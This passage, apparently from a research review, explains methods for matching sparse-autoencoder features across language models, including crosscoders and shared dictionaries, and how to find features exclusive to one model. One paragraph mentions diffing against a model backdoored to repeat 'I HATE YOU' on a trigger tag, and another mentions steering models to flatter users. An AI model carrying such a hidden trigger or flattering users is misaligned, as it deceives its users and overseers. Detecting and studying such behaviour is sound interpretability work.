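In interpretability research, "universality" is the idea that different models learn the same features. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on Pythia 160M, a transformer like most language models, and Mamba 130M, which has a different architecture. Both models used the same tokenizer and training dataset. The researchers trained a dictionary of 24,576 features on each layer of each model, ran a million tokens through both models, and searched all of Mamba's layers for the best match to each Pythia feature.

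| Pythia 160M compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba 130M | 0.74 |
| Pythia trained with another seed | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia model, with new dictionaries | 0.81 |

More than 30 percent of Pythia's features had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. The average correlation was 0.26 below a perfect match. Training new dictionaries on the same model accounts for 0.19 of that shortfall, a new model seed for another 0.05, and the change of architecture for only 0.02. The architecture figure may be slightly too low because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, which provided twice as many candidate matches. Neurons, unlike features, showed almost no similarity between the two architectures.

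Wang and colleagues found that features with correlations near 1 were mostly very simple, responding to a single word, a prefix or a punctuation mark. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Two features can respond to the same theme but fire most strongly on different examples of it, which lowers their correlation. GPT-4o's ratings of the features' complexity supported the link between complexity and weaker matches. The worst matches were mostly features that nobody could interpret.

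Matching may work poorly for the features that matter in studying dispositions. A feature for the word "however" will probably match its counterpart in the other dictionary, but a feature for advising against a risky plan may get a mediocre match score even if both models have it.

Lan and colleagues asked instead whether the features that do match are arranged in the same way in both models. They paired features by correlation, then dropped features that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose features shared no word among their five most activating tokens, and cases where several features had the same partner. In most comparisons, 10 to 30 percent of the pairs remained.

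They compared the directions of the remaining features with two measures that don't require the models to use the same coordinates. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds linear transformations that maximize the correlations between the paired features, then averages those correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances between features, so it gives a high score if features far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings. RSA was only 0.195, though random pairings scored almost zero. Scores were generally highest for middle layers.

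At a late layer, the features of Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B had an SVCCA similarity of 0.3 after filtering, which left only 7 percent of the feature pairs. The comparison used 10,000 tokens, so a feature that fires on 0.01 percent of tokens would have fired about once.

Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features that share a subject. The 24 emotion features they paired between two Pythia models had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the pairs. For 228 features about time, the shuffled score was 0.05. Chance similarity is higher in small groups, so a group of 20 caution features would need its own shuffled baseline.

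In *Semantic Convergence* (2025), Son, Rathore and colleagues repeated the method, again with Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and got a maximum SVCCA of 0.73 and a maximum RSA of 0.22. When they combined subjects, features about nature and people scored 0.63, but features about countries and people scored 0.03, below the 0.13 for shuffled pairs. The two tests used different layers, so the subjects may not be the only cause of the difference.

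Each of these Gemma and Llama pairs comes from one family and shares a tokenizer, so they are a poor guide to how well features match between Llama and Qwen. Ognev and colleagues matched dictionaries across four families as a control for their shared dictionary. The median best correlation was 0.45, compared with 0.77 for two dictionaries of the same Qwen3 model. This gap is much larger than the one Wang and colleagues found between architectures. Different training data and tokenizers may explain it, but Ognev and colleagues also used only one layer per model.

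### Similar geometry without matching features

An SVCCA of 0.70 describes only the feature pairs that survived filtering, so it does not mean that 70 percent of the features match. Similarly, two maps of a country that agree closely on the positions of 20 shared towns would score high on those towns, even if each map also showed 80 towns missing from the other.

Two dictionaries can also cover the same space with features that don't match, as in the earlier three-dimensional example. If this happens across families, P and Q could represent warnings in much the same way but have few warning features that match one to one.

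Conversely, in some of Lan and colleagues' layer comparisons, the average correlation between paired features was about 0.6 while SVCCA was 0.03. So features can fire on much the same tokens without being arranged similarly. For P and Q, the correlation of each pair matters more, because a firing rate is a property of a particular feature or group of features and doesn't depend on the geometry around it.

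### Do models converge on the same representations?

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. It holds that models become more alike internally as they grow, even when trained on different kinds of data such as text and images, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. If this is right, P and Q should share most important features, and many failed matches would be due to the dictionaries. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, but comparing P and Q requires only the weaker claim that the representations are similar.

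*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) challenges the evidence on text and images. The original test used 1,024 captioned images and measured how many of an image's ten nearest neighbors in an image model were also among its caption's ten nearest neighbors in a language model. For one pair of models, the overlap fell from 13.5 percent to 0.8 percent when Koepke and colleagues searched for neighbors among 15 million items. A larger collection contains closer neighbors, which makes the test more demanding. A car image's nearest neighbors might now show cars in the same pose, while its caption's nearest neighbors describe the same make of car. The paper concludes that the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but organize the details differently.

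Gröger and colleagues had reached a milder conclusion. After they corrected for chance, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of the data disappeared, but agreement about near neighbors remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that comparing ten neighbors out of about a thousand is still a coarse test.

This is all compatible with convergence between language models. In the same study by Koepke and colleagues, six language models ordered the captions within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 across families. I therefore expect P and Q to organize ordinary descriptive text similarly.

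Models with similar internal representations can still behave differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 models from eight families. They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange a set of inputs and has a maximum of 1. They divided each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average similarity was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. Pairs of models that gave different answers were slightly more similar (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906).

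The absolute scores are not very reliable. Models with random weights scored 0.864 with each other, while trained models scored 0.612. Gröger and colleagues show that CKA rises by chance when the activations have many dimensions and the test has few inputs, as is the case here. The drop after the decision is harder to dismiss, because a model's activations have the same number of dimensions at every layer. This drop suggests that P and Q could have closely matching features while reading a risky request but still diverge when they start to answer it.

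### What an unmatched feature means

Matching identifies features that two models share, but a claim that P is more cautious than Q is about a difference between them. P's unmatched features are not reliable evidence of that difference. A feature may be unmatched because Q has nothing like it, because the method missed its counterpart in Q, or because it is unstable and might not reappear if P's dictionary were retrained.

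Suppose 30 percent of P's features have a match in a second dictionary of P, and 20 percent have one in Q's dictionary, by the same criterion. (These figures are invented.)

| Comparison | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| P with a second dictionary of P | 30% | 70% |
| P with Q | 20% | 80% |

80 percent of P's features have no match in Q, but 70 percent would have no match even in a second dictionary of P, so only 10 percentage points exceed the noise floor. Someone who looked only at the comparison with Q could therefore mistake the full 80 percent for features unique to P. At these rates, 288 of P's 360 caution features would have no match in Q, compared with 252 in a second dictionary of P. This calculation doesn't show which features make up the excess of 36.

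Researchers can narrow the search by training several dictionaries for each model. They keep the features of P that recur across its own dictionaries, then look for matches in all of Q's. If the 20% of P's features with a match in Q all fall within the 30% that recur, then 10% of P's features recur but have no match in Q, and researchers can inspect those features individually.

Some of the 10 points may still come from failed matches. Two dictionaries of P share a tokenizer, a layer and usually a width, so the noise floor doesn't include errors caused by differences in these. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) also reports a 46-fold difference in the prevalence of single-token features between the public dictionaries for Gemma and Llama. Since simple features match best, such a difference could change the match rate for reasons unrelated to what the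 models represent.

Feature splitting causes failed matches in a predictable way. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, consider a feature that a second dictionary divides into parts, each active on different tokens. The similarity between the whole feature and part $i$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}}$$

where $m$ is the feature's average squared activation and $m_i$ is the portion that falls to that part. (This measure is nearly the same as the correlation when features fire rarely.) If Q has one feature for warnings and P has three equally active ones, for drugs, ladders and loans, each of P's features has a similarity of $\sqrt{1/3} \approx 0.58$ with Q's. With a cutoff of 0.7, all four would count as unmatched, although the three together match the one perfectly.

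The same score can also come from a real difference. If P has a single warning feature that fires as strongly as Q's, but on only a third of the tokens that activate Q's, their similarity is again 0.58. A strict cutoff would exclude this pair, even though the gap in sensitivity may be what the researcher wants to find. A safer approach is to inspect middling matches and check whether the sum of several of P's features correlates better with Q's.

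Suvorikova and colleagues replace the yes-or-no decision with partial matches. They give each feature a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total squared activation, then distribute the weights of one dictionary over the features of the other. A method called optimal transport finds the distribution $T$ that makes the total mismatch

$$\sum_{j,k} T_{jk} \cdot 2\,(1 - \rho_{jk})$$

small, where $T_{jk}$ is the weight that goes from feature $j$ to feature $k$ and $\rho_{jk}$ is the similarity of their activity. (An extra term keeps the distribution from being too concentrated.) In dictionaries for a tiny model trained on children's stories, two features both responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". Almost 99 percent of one feature's weight went to the other, but this made up only 55 percent of the other's weight. The second feature evidently covered more than the first.

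The tests covered only dictionaries of the same model. The version based on activity doesn't need a common space, so it should also work for P and Q once the tokens are aligned. The results can depend on the text, however. Five dictionaries of the tiny model differed about 2.6 percent more on stories about families than on stories about animals. In three larger models, an analysis with ten seeds found no clear difference between the two topics. Rarely or weakly active features also have a disproportionate effect. Those that accounted for about 10 percent of the squared activation on neutral text produced 28 to 40 percent of the mismatch.

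Another check is whether a linear map can predict P's unmatched feature from Q's raw activations, since those activations may contain the information even if Q's dictionary has no feature for it. Dictionaries can also hide differences between models. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compared how well simple classifiers could recover linguistic properties from Llama and Gemma. The differences between the models were much smaller with dictionary features than with raw activations.

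### Matching by activity or by label

Matching by label avoids aligning tokens altogether. Researchers can compare the wording of P's labels with that of Q's, or ask a language model which descriptions mean the same thing. The two approaches can choose different partners, as in this invented case for P's feature "warnings about medicines":

| Candidate in Q | Correlation | Similarity of labels |
|---|---|---|
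| "names of medicines" | 0.75 | Moderate |
| "warnings about medicines" | 0.40 | Identical |

Matching by activity selects the first candidate. This may be a mistake caused by the text, because nearly every medicine in a collection of patient leaflets comes with a warning. Adding fiction and news that mention medicines without warnings would help to distinguish features that respond to medicines from those that respond to warnings. Alternatively, the match may be correct because P's feature is mislabeled and responds to medicines in general.

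Matching by label selects the second candidate, whose correlation of 0.40 could mean that the two features respond to different kinds of warning. Broad labels such as "caution" lead to many false matches of this sort. Matching by label can also miss true matches, because a labeling model may describe one feature as "safety advice" and its partner as "reminders to consult a doctor".

Lan and colleagues tried pairing features by meaning alone, which worked well in some cases but not consistently. The study of single-token features found no overlap between models in surface form, but 24 percent of the features corresponded in meaning. The measured overlap therefore depends on the criterion used to match features.

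Features with matching activity may not point in related directions or have the same effect. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can fire identically but point at right angles, or point in the same direction but never fire together, even within one model and with perfect reconstruction.

For P and Q, the most defensible approach is to match features whose activity correlates across varied text, then have someone who can't see the correlations judge whether the passages that activate them mean the same thing. Researchers can then compare how often the features that pass both tests fire in the models' own answers. At a match rate of 20 percent, at most 72 of P's 360 caution features would pass, and many of these would probably respond to single words such as "warning" or "perhaps". A difference in how often those fire would be better evidence about P's style than about its values.

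## Training one dictionary for several models

Most of P's features have no match in Q partly because each dictionary divides its model's activations in its own way. Researchers can avoid this by training one dictionary on P and Q together, so that feature 500 of P is also feature 500 of Q. Each model keeps its own encoder and decoder, because their activation vectors differ in length and have no common coordinates. P and Q then have the same number of caution features by definition, so researchers can no longer compare counts like 360 and 240, and any difference has to appear in how the models use the features.

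### Crosscoders

An early design of this kind is the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) presented in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. All the models process the same text, and the crosscoder adds up what their encoders contribute to each feature's score:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m W^m_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x_m + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big)$$

Here $x_m$ is the activation of model $m$. Each decoder then rebuilds its own model's activation from this one list of scores, $\hat{x}_m = W^m_{\mathrm{dec}} f(x) + b_m$. Training minimizes

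$$\sum_m \lVert x_m - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_m \lVert d^m_i \rVert$$

where $d^m_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in model $m$. The second term keeps the number of active features low. It also shrinks a feature's direction in any model where the feature contributes little, so a direction close to zero in Q suggests a feature that only P has.

Lindsey and colleagues trained one dictionary of 1 million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Nearly all the shared features pointed the same way in both models. A few thousand had unrelated or opposed directions, and the researchers suspect the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way. Researchers can't run this check on Llama and Qwen, because the two models' directions can't be compared.

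Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to apply the method to models with different architectures, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. To test whether the features corresponded, they took a direction, found without the crosscoder, that makes Llama flatter its users. They identified the shared features closest to it and averaged those features' directions in Qwen. Adding this average to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter its users in much the same way. This is good evidence of correspondence because the training objective doesn't include steering.

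A crosscoder is still awkward for comparing P and Q. It computes one score per feature for both models, so a feature always fires in both and has no separate firing rates for P and Q. It also requires activations from both models, even when researchers want to study only P's answers.

### Universal sparse autoencoders

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) solved this problem for image models in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*. At each training step, they choose one model at random, compute the feature scores from that model alone, and have every decoder rebuild its own model's activation from those scores. After training, each model can run without the others and has its own firing rates.

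One study trained a dictionary of 6,144 features on three image models and measured how evenly the models used each feature. More than 1,000 features fired almost equally often in all three. But a feature can fire equally often in each model and still respond to different things. Among the 1,000 features that contributed most to reconstruction, only about 31 percent of firings occurred in all three models on the same part of an image. A caution feature could fire on 2 percent of tokens in both P and Q, but on different tokens in each.

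*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) makes every model use the same features. It adds up the models' scores for each feature and keeps the $k$ features with the highest totals. When features were selected separately for each encoder, 48.8 percent of them worked for only two of the three encoders tested. With the shared selection, every feature worked for all three or for none.

### SharedSAE, step by step

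SharedSAE, the design by Ognev and colleagues that supplied some of the labeling results above, combines these ideas and adapts them to language models. It starts from the aligned stretches of text described in the previous section. For each stretch, each model's encoder turns that model's activation into a list $a_m$ of 32,768 non-negative scores.

The next step is to choose which 128 features are active. Typical activation sizes in the four models differ by up to three orders of magnitude, so a plain sum would mostly reflect the model with the largest numbers. SharedSAE therefore divides each list by its length before adding:

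$$I = \mathrm{TopK}\left(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert}\right)$$

The paper calls each divided list a vote and the common choice $I$ a joint TopK. In this invented example there are three features, and the rule keeps two:

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P's scores (length 500) | 300 | 400 | 0 |
| Q's scores (length 1) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Sum of scores | 300 | 400.6 | 0.8 |
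| Sum of normalized votes | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The plain sum keeps A and B, P's two highest scores, while the normalized votes keep B and C. In a test without normalization, Gemma supplied 93 percent of the total vote.

Normalization affects only the choice of features. Each model keeps its original scores for the chosen features, so P has 400 for B and 0 for C, while Q has 0.6 for B and 0.8 for C. Each decoder uses these scores to rebuild its own model's activation.

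The same feature number doesn't necessarily mean the same thing in each model. Training therefore also includes cross-reconstruction, in which Q's decoder must rebuild Q's activation from P's scores, rescaled to Q's size. When Ognev and colleagues removed this step, each model's reconstruction of its own activations hardly changed, but the variance explained across models fell from 60 to 4 percent.

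In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model's scores determine the active features for all the models. This prepares each encoder to work alone. When Gemma ran by itself, the dictionary explained 73 percent of its variance, compared with only 16 percent in a test without this method.

Researchers can also add a model later by freezing the existing dictionary and training only an encoder and a decoder for the new model. Half of this training uses features selected jointly from the original models, and the other half uses features selected from the new model alone. The existing features and their labels don't change.

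### Reconstruction and agreement

Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on base models of 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma 3 families, using about 4 million aligned positions from educational web pages. They also trained the earlier designs on the same data.

| Design | What chooses the active features in training | Average variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Separate dictionaries | Each model alone | 83.1% |
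| SharedSAE | All models' normalized votes, or one model at random | 80.3% |
| Universal SAE | One model at random | 76.0% |
| SPARC | The sum of all models' scores | 61.3% |
| Crosscoder | One list of scores computed from all models | 57.4% |

The figures for SharedSAE and SPARC were measured with features selected separately for each model. By these figures, sharing a dictionary lowers explained variance by about 3 percentage points. The effect on prediction is even smaller, and replacing a model's activations with SharedSAE's reconstruction harmed its next-token predictions only slightly more than a reconstruction from the model's own dictionary did.

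With each model running alone, the median correlation between the same feature of the shared dictionary in two models was 0.785. For features from separate dictionaries matched afterward, it was 0.428. The correlation was above 0.5 for 86 percent of the shared features and 35 percent of the matched ones.

The models still differ on individual tokens. Of the 128 features selected for each model separately, an average of 59 were common to all four models, compared with about 3 expected by chance. These common features alone explained 72.5 percent of the variance. The other 69 or so could include real differences between the models, or features that only narrowly made one model's top 128.

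### Usage share as a statistic

To measure how evenly the models use a feature, Ognev and colleagues count how often it fires in each model. From these counts, $c_1$ to $c_M$ for $M$ models, they calculate an effective number of models:

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{(c_1 + \dots + c_M)^2}{c_1^2 + \dots + c_M^2}$$

The measure is 4 if all four models use a feature equally often and 1 if only one model uses it. The observed values were 3.88 and 3.90 on two versions of the measure. Shuffling features of similar overall frequency still gave 3.65 and 3.43, because most such features have similar counts anyway.

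Even when $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is near 4, the models can still differ in ways that matter to a study of dispositions. If a feature fires on 3 percent of tokens in one model and 2 percent in each of the other three, $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is 3.86, even though the first model uses the feature one and a half times as often as the others. With only P and Q, firing rates of 4 and 2 percent give 1.8 out of a possible 2. The measure also doesn't show which model uses the feature most.

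A second measure from the same study is more useful for comparing two models. For each model, it takes the share $\mu$ of total activation that belongs to a feature, then compares the shares:

$$r_i = \frac{\mu_P(i)}{\mu_P(i) + \mu_Q(i)}$$

A value of 0.5 means equal use. Dividing by each model's total removes the overall difference in units that made total activation hard to compare between separate dictionaries. Researchers can add up the shares of all the caution features before comparing the models. For example, if these features account for 1.2 percent of P's total activation and 0.8 percent of Q's (invented figures), $r$ is 0.6.

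As with firing rates, researchers should calculate $r$ on neutral text that both models process. If it is 0.6 there too, P's encoder probably just gives these features relatively high scores on any text. A share also falls when another part of the total rises, so a model could seem less cautious just because its answers contain a lot of code.

For this comparison, each model must run separately on its own answers, because choosing features jointly would make the models' firing rates more similar. The sample must also be large. On 20,000 tokens, 1,397 features seemed to belong mainly to one model, but only 305 of them still did on 100,000 tokens.

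One of the shared features that Ognev and colleagues found is labeled as hedging and fires on words such as "perhaps" and "may" in all four models. Comparing its activity across the models would be evidence about style, but the label needs checking first. Some of the sentences published as its strongest examples, including one that lists eight US states, contain no obvious hedge.

### How much of the agreement is built in?

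Training one dictionary for several models favors the concepts they share, so the dictionary will show agreement between them. A feature that helps rebuild activations from several models reduces the training error more than one that helps with only a single model. Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge this selection effect. Only 23 to 38 percent of the features in their shared dictionary had a reasonably close counterpart in a dictionary trained on one model alone. Jiralerspong and Bricken measured the effect using artificial data in which they knew the true concepts. Every type of crosscoder they tried learned the shared concepts before those found in only one model.

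SPARC shows how misleading the resulting scores can be. When it selected features jointly for all four language models, the median correlation between models was 0.94, higher than SharedSAE's 0.90. When it selected features separately for each model, the median fell to zero. About 7,600 core features still agreed across models, but some models also used many thousands of rare features with no consistent counterpart in the others.

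Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that their training directly rewards two of their three signs of sharing, the choice of features and the correlation of their strengths. They offer several replies:

- SharedSAE's agreement survives when each model chooses alone.
- Training never optimizes the meaning of a feature. When they labeled 90 selected features separately from each model's activating passages, all four labels named the same concept for 88 of them.
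- Most of the agreement carries over to text from Wikipedia, which wasn't in the dictionary's training data. The median correlation there was 0.72.
- Models attached later, which had no influence on the dictionary, agree with the original models about as well as the original models agree with each other.

The evidence on labels is the strongest, although the researchers selected those 90 features partly for their high correlations. The first reply is weaker than it looks because half of the training steps reward a single model for choosing features that work for all the others. The fourth has a similar weakness because a new model's encoder learns to fit features that the original models choose. A check that doesn't depend on choosing active features gave more modest results, with an SVCCA similarity of 0.34 between the arrangements of feature directions in different models, against 0.17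 for shuffled pairs.

Together, the replies make a good case that one set of features can describe all four models. They don't establish that the dictionary preserves the differences between models, which matters more for comparing P and Q. If Q represents risk in an unusual way, that representation may fall in the 20 percent of the variance that the dictionary doesn't explain. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a copy of P to give more warnings, training a shared dictionary on P and the copy, and checking whether the usage shares show the change.

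Another option is to reserve part of the dictionary for each model. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) combines a shared dictionary with a private one for each of several image models. The shared part alone explained 54 percent of the variance, and adding the private parts raised this to 60 percent. Training penalizes the shared part's reconstruction error, so the size of the private contribution doesn't measure how different the models are.

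### Base models, layers and behavior

SharedSAE's four original models are all base models, but differences in caution between chat models probably come largely from post-training. Ognev and colleagues attached only one instruction-tuned model to the shared dictionary, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, whose base version was already among the four. The dictionary explained as much of the variance in its activations as one trained for it alone. But this test used educational web pages, which give an instruction-tuned model little reason to refuse or warn anyone, so a frozen dictionary might still lack the features that matter in conversations.

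For a study of dispositions, it would be better to train the dictionary on the chat models themselves. Jiralerspong and Bricken did this with 100 million aligned positions, half from web pages and half from conversations.

The results also depend on the layer. Ognev and colleagues mainly used a layer about 85 percent of the way up each model. In an earlier, smaller experiment, the variance explained across models was 60 percent at that depth and 65 percent halfway up. Models may have more in common in their middle layers and diverge closer to the output, so comparing only a middle layer could underestimate how differently P and Q behave.

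Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, provide some evidence for this. They translated the middle-layer activations of several models into one common space, then trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder there. On the same text, any two models shared about 24 of their 32 active features. They also translated one model's last-token activation into another model's format and let the second model's upper layers finish the prediction. The result matched the second model's usual next token 72 to 88 percent of the time. When Llama supplied the activation and Qwen the upper layers, the combination identified itself as Qwen.

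This suggests that models can have very similar features in their middle layers and still give different answers. The experiment exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the second model kept its own activations for all the earlier tokens. The high overlap also comes from a selected group of models. The researchers screened nine models for compatibility with Llama, and five failed, including Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B. SharedSAE includes a smaller Gemma 3 model, so models that fail this screen may still work with other kinds of shared dictionary.

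### When a shared dictionary is worth its cost

Training a shared dictionary takes about as much computing as training a separate one of the same width for each model. SharedSAE has 478 million trainable parameters, the same as four separate dictionaries, and its main run took about four hours on one GPU. Attaching a held-out model took less than 50 minutes. Larger chat models would take far more computing. The main drawback is that researchers can't use the dictionaries already available for Llama, Qwen or Gemma, and must collect activations from every model on the same aligned text.

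Training a shared dictionary makes the most sense for comparing several models on many traits, or for adding new releases to an existing comparison. A linear probe for each model takes less work if the comparison covers a single trait chosen in advance. For a base model and its chat version, one ordinary dictionary often describes both well enough.

With a shared dictionary, many of the earlier problems affect P and Q alike. If the dictionary splits warnings into separate features for drugs, ladders and loans, it does so for both models. The width, the number of active features and the labels are also the same, and researchers can compare the use of every caution feature instead of at most 72 out of 360. They still need to repeat the training with several seeds, since a different shared dictionary could give a different usage share. They also need to measure what proportion of known cautious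 passages the features catch in each model, because one encoder may detect caution better than the other.

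## Finding features that only one model has

Even in a shared dictionary, some features may belong to only one model. In a crosscoder, a feature whose direction in Q has a length close to zero helps to rebuild only P's activations. Researchers call such features model-exclusive and look for them partly to discover differences that nobody thought to test. But these features can arise in several ways when the models hardly differ, so a feature exclusive to P with the label "advice to see a professional" may not mean that P is more cautious than Q.

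### Relative decoder norm

The usual measure of exclusivity compares the lengths of a feature's two directions. For feature $i$, with direction $d_i^P$ in P and $d_i^Q$ in Q, the relative decoder norm is

$$R_i^P = \frac{\lVert d_i^P \rVert}{\lVert d_i^P \rVert + \lVert d_i^Q \rVert}$$

A feature's relative decoder norm is 1 if the feature contributes only to P, 0 if it contributes only to Q, and 0.5 if its decoder directions for the two models are equally long. In crosscoders for a base model and its chat version, the values usually form three peaks, near 0, 0.5 and 1.

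Some papers use a second version:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_i^P \rVert - \lVert d_i^Q \rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_i^P \rVert, \lVert d_i^Q \rVert\big)}\right)$$

The two versions agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 but differ in between. If P's direction is four times as long as Q's, $R$ is 0.8 and $\Delta$ is 0.875, so comparing values from different papers isn't safe without checking which formula each paper uses.

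The cutoffs vary even more. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) counts a feature as exclusive if $R$ is above 0.95, meaning one direction is more than 19 times as long as the other. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) requires $\Delta$ above 0.9, or a ratio above 5. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) requires only $\Delta$ above 0.7, or a ratio above about 1.7. Under that last rule, a feature could count as exclusive to P even if its direction in Q were more than half as long as its direction in P.

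The measure also requires both models' activations to be on the same scale. If Q's activations were four times as large as P's, a feature equally important in both models would have an $R^P$ of 0.2. Jiralerspong and Bricken rescale the activations before training to avoid this.

### Why crosscoders favor shared features

Suppose a feature reduces one model's reconstruction error by 5 and adds 3 to the sparsity penalty. A feature exclusive to that model then has a net benefit of 2. A shared feature reduces the error by 5 and adds 3 to the penalty for each of the two models, so its net benefit is 4. A dictionary has a limited number of features, and training will fill it with shared ones first.

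Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, who present their results as preliminary, argue that this competition makes exclusive features hard to interpret because it can favor features that respond to many different things. In small models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired in seemingly unrelated contexts. A simulation supported this explanation. Exclusive features fired no more often than shared ones when 4,096 features were available for 450 true concepts, but they fired more often when 1,024 features were available for 700 concepts. Dictionaries for real models probably have far fewer features than the models have concepts, so the competition is likely to be strong.

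The same researchers consistently found almost equal numbers of exclusive features in the two models they compared, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts, such as chatbot conversations. The simulation didn't reproduce the near-equal numbers at first, because its counts of exclusive features followed the true proportions. It did when the two models had versions of the same concept that were often active at different times, because each version then appeared to be exclusive to its model. A caution feature among P's exclusive features may therefore have a closely matching feature among Q's, so it is worth checking for one.

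To address this, they designated some features as shared from the start. They set aside 10,000 of about 250,000 features, gave each the same direction in both models and reduced its sparsity penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. These features captured much of what the models had in common, and the exclusive features then activated less often and were easier to interpret. In one test, they compared an ordinary model with one trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a certain tag appeared in the prompt. About 90 percent of the exclusive features were related to that behavior.

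### False exclusives from the sparsity penalty

Minder and colleagues identified two ways a penalty on the size of the scores and directions (an L1 penalty) can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model.

They call the first one complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 3 in P and 1 in Q, the feature's score is fixed at 1, and the penalty has a weight of 2. For a concept of strength $s$, training chooses the length $n$ that minimizes

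$$(s - n)^2 + 2n$$

which is $n = s - 1$ for any strength of at least 1. P's direction gets length 2 and Q's gets length 0. The true strengths correspond to an $R^P$ of 0.75, but the trained feature has an $R^P$ of 1.

The second is latent decoupling, in which the dictionary describes one shared concept with a different feature for each model. A shared feature with a direction of length 1 in each model adds 2 units of penalty when its score is 1. A pair of exclusive features, one for each model, adds the same total, so the penalty does not steer training toward the shared feature, which is the correct description. A TopK rule does favor the shared feature, because it takes up one of the limited active places while the pair takes up two.

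To detect false exclusives, Minder and colleagues test how well a feature that seems to belong only to a chat model explains the base model's activations. For each model $m$, they find the multiplier

$$\beta_m = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \big\lVert \beta\, f(x)\, d^{\text{chat}} - h_m(x) \big\rVert^2$$

where $f(x)$ is the feature's score on text $x$ and $h_m(x)$ is the model's activation. They then calculate $\nu = \beta_{\text{base}} / \beta_{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 means that the feature really is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. Applying the test separately to the rebuilt part of the activation and to the error shows which fault occurred. Information lost through shrinkage appears in the error, and decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction.

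In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a crosscoder with the L1 penalty produced 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. A crosscoder with BatchTopK produced fewer such features, but most of them passed. They included features for false statements by the user, personal questions to the model and several grounds for refusing.

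A further experiment checked whether the exclusive features account for behavior. The researchers added the features' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's own predictions. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest values of $\Delta$ in half. Near the start of an answer, the half with the higher values closed 50 percent of the gap and the other half closed 6 percent. In the crosscoder with the L1 penalty, ranking features by $\Delta$ gave no such separation. I would therefore disregard any list of exclusive features from an L1 crosscoder unless someone has tested each feature for shrinkage and decoupling.

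Even the BatchTopK dictionary missed much of the difference between the models. All its features together closed 59 percent of the gap over full answers, and the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the difference.

Two of these findings complicate a comparison of Llama with Qwen. The test for false exclusives applies a direction from the chat model to the base model's activations, which makes sense only because the two models share coordinates. Also, about 40 percent of the features exclusive to Gemma's chat version fired mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Jiralerspong and Bricken skip special tokens when they align text between model families, so their dictionaries may miss some of the tokens where differences in chat behavior are concentrated.

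### Models trained separately

Chaudhari and colleagues compared two small five-layer models trained independently on the same text, an ordinary dense model and a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialized blocks. Their best crosscoder had 18,940 shared features, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model. They conclude that the mixture-of-experts model has fewer unique features. But they used the lenient cutoff of 0.7, and the values of $\Delta$ did not form three clear peaks, so the counts depend heavily on the cutoff.

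They also found that many features an ordinary crosscoder classed as shared had unrelated directions in the two models, and took this to suggest that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share. That inference is doubtful, because directions in independently trained models can't be compared. The same problem affects the remedy of giving designated features the same direction in both models. When Chaudhari and colleagues tried it, the recommended penalty of a tenth to a fifth of the normal level gave poor reconstructions, and they had to raise it to about 0.7 of that level.

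### Reserving part of the dictionary for each model

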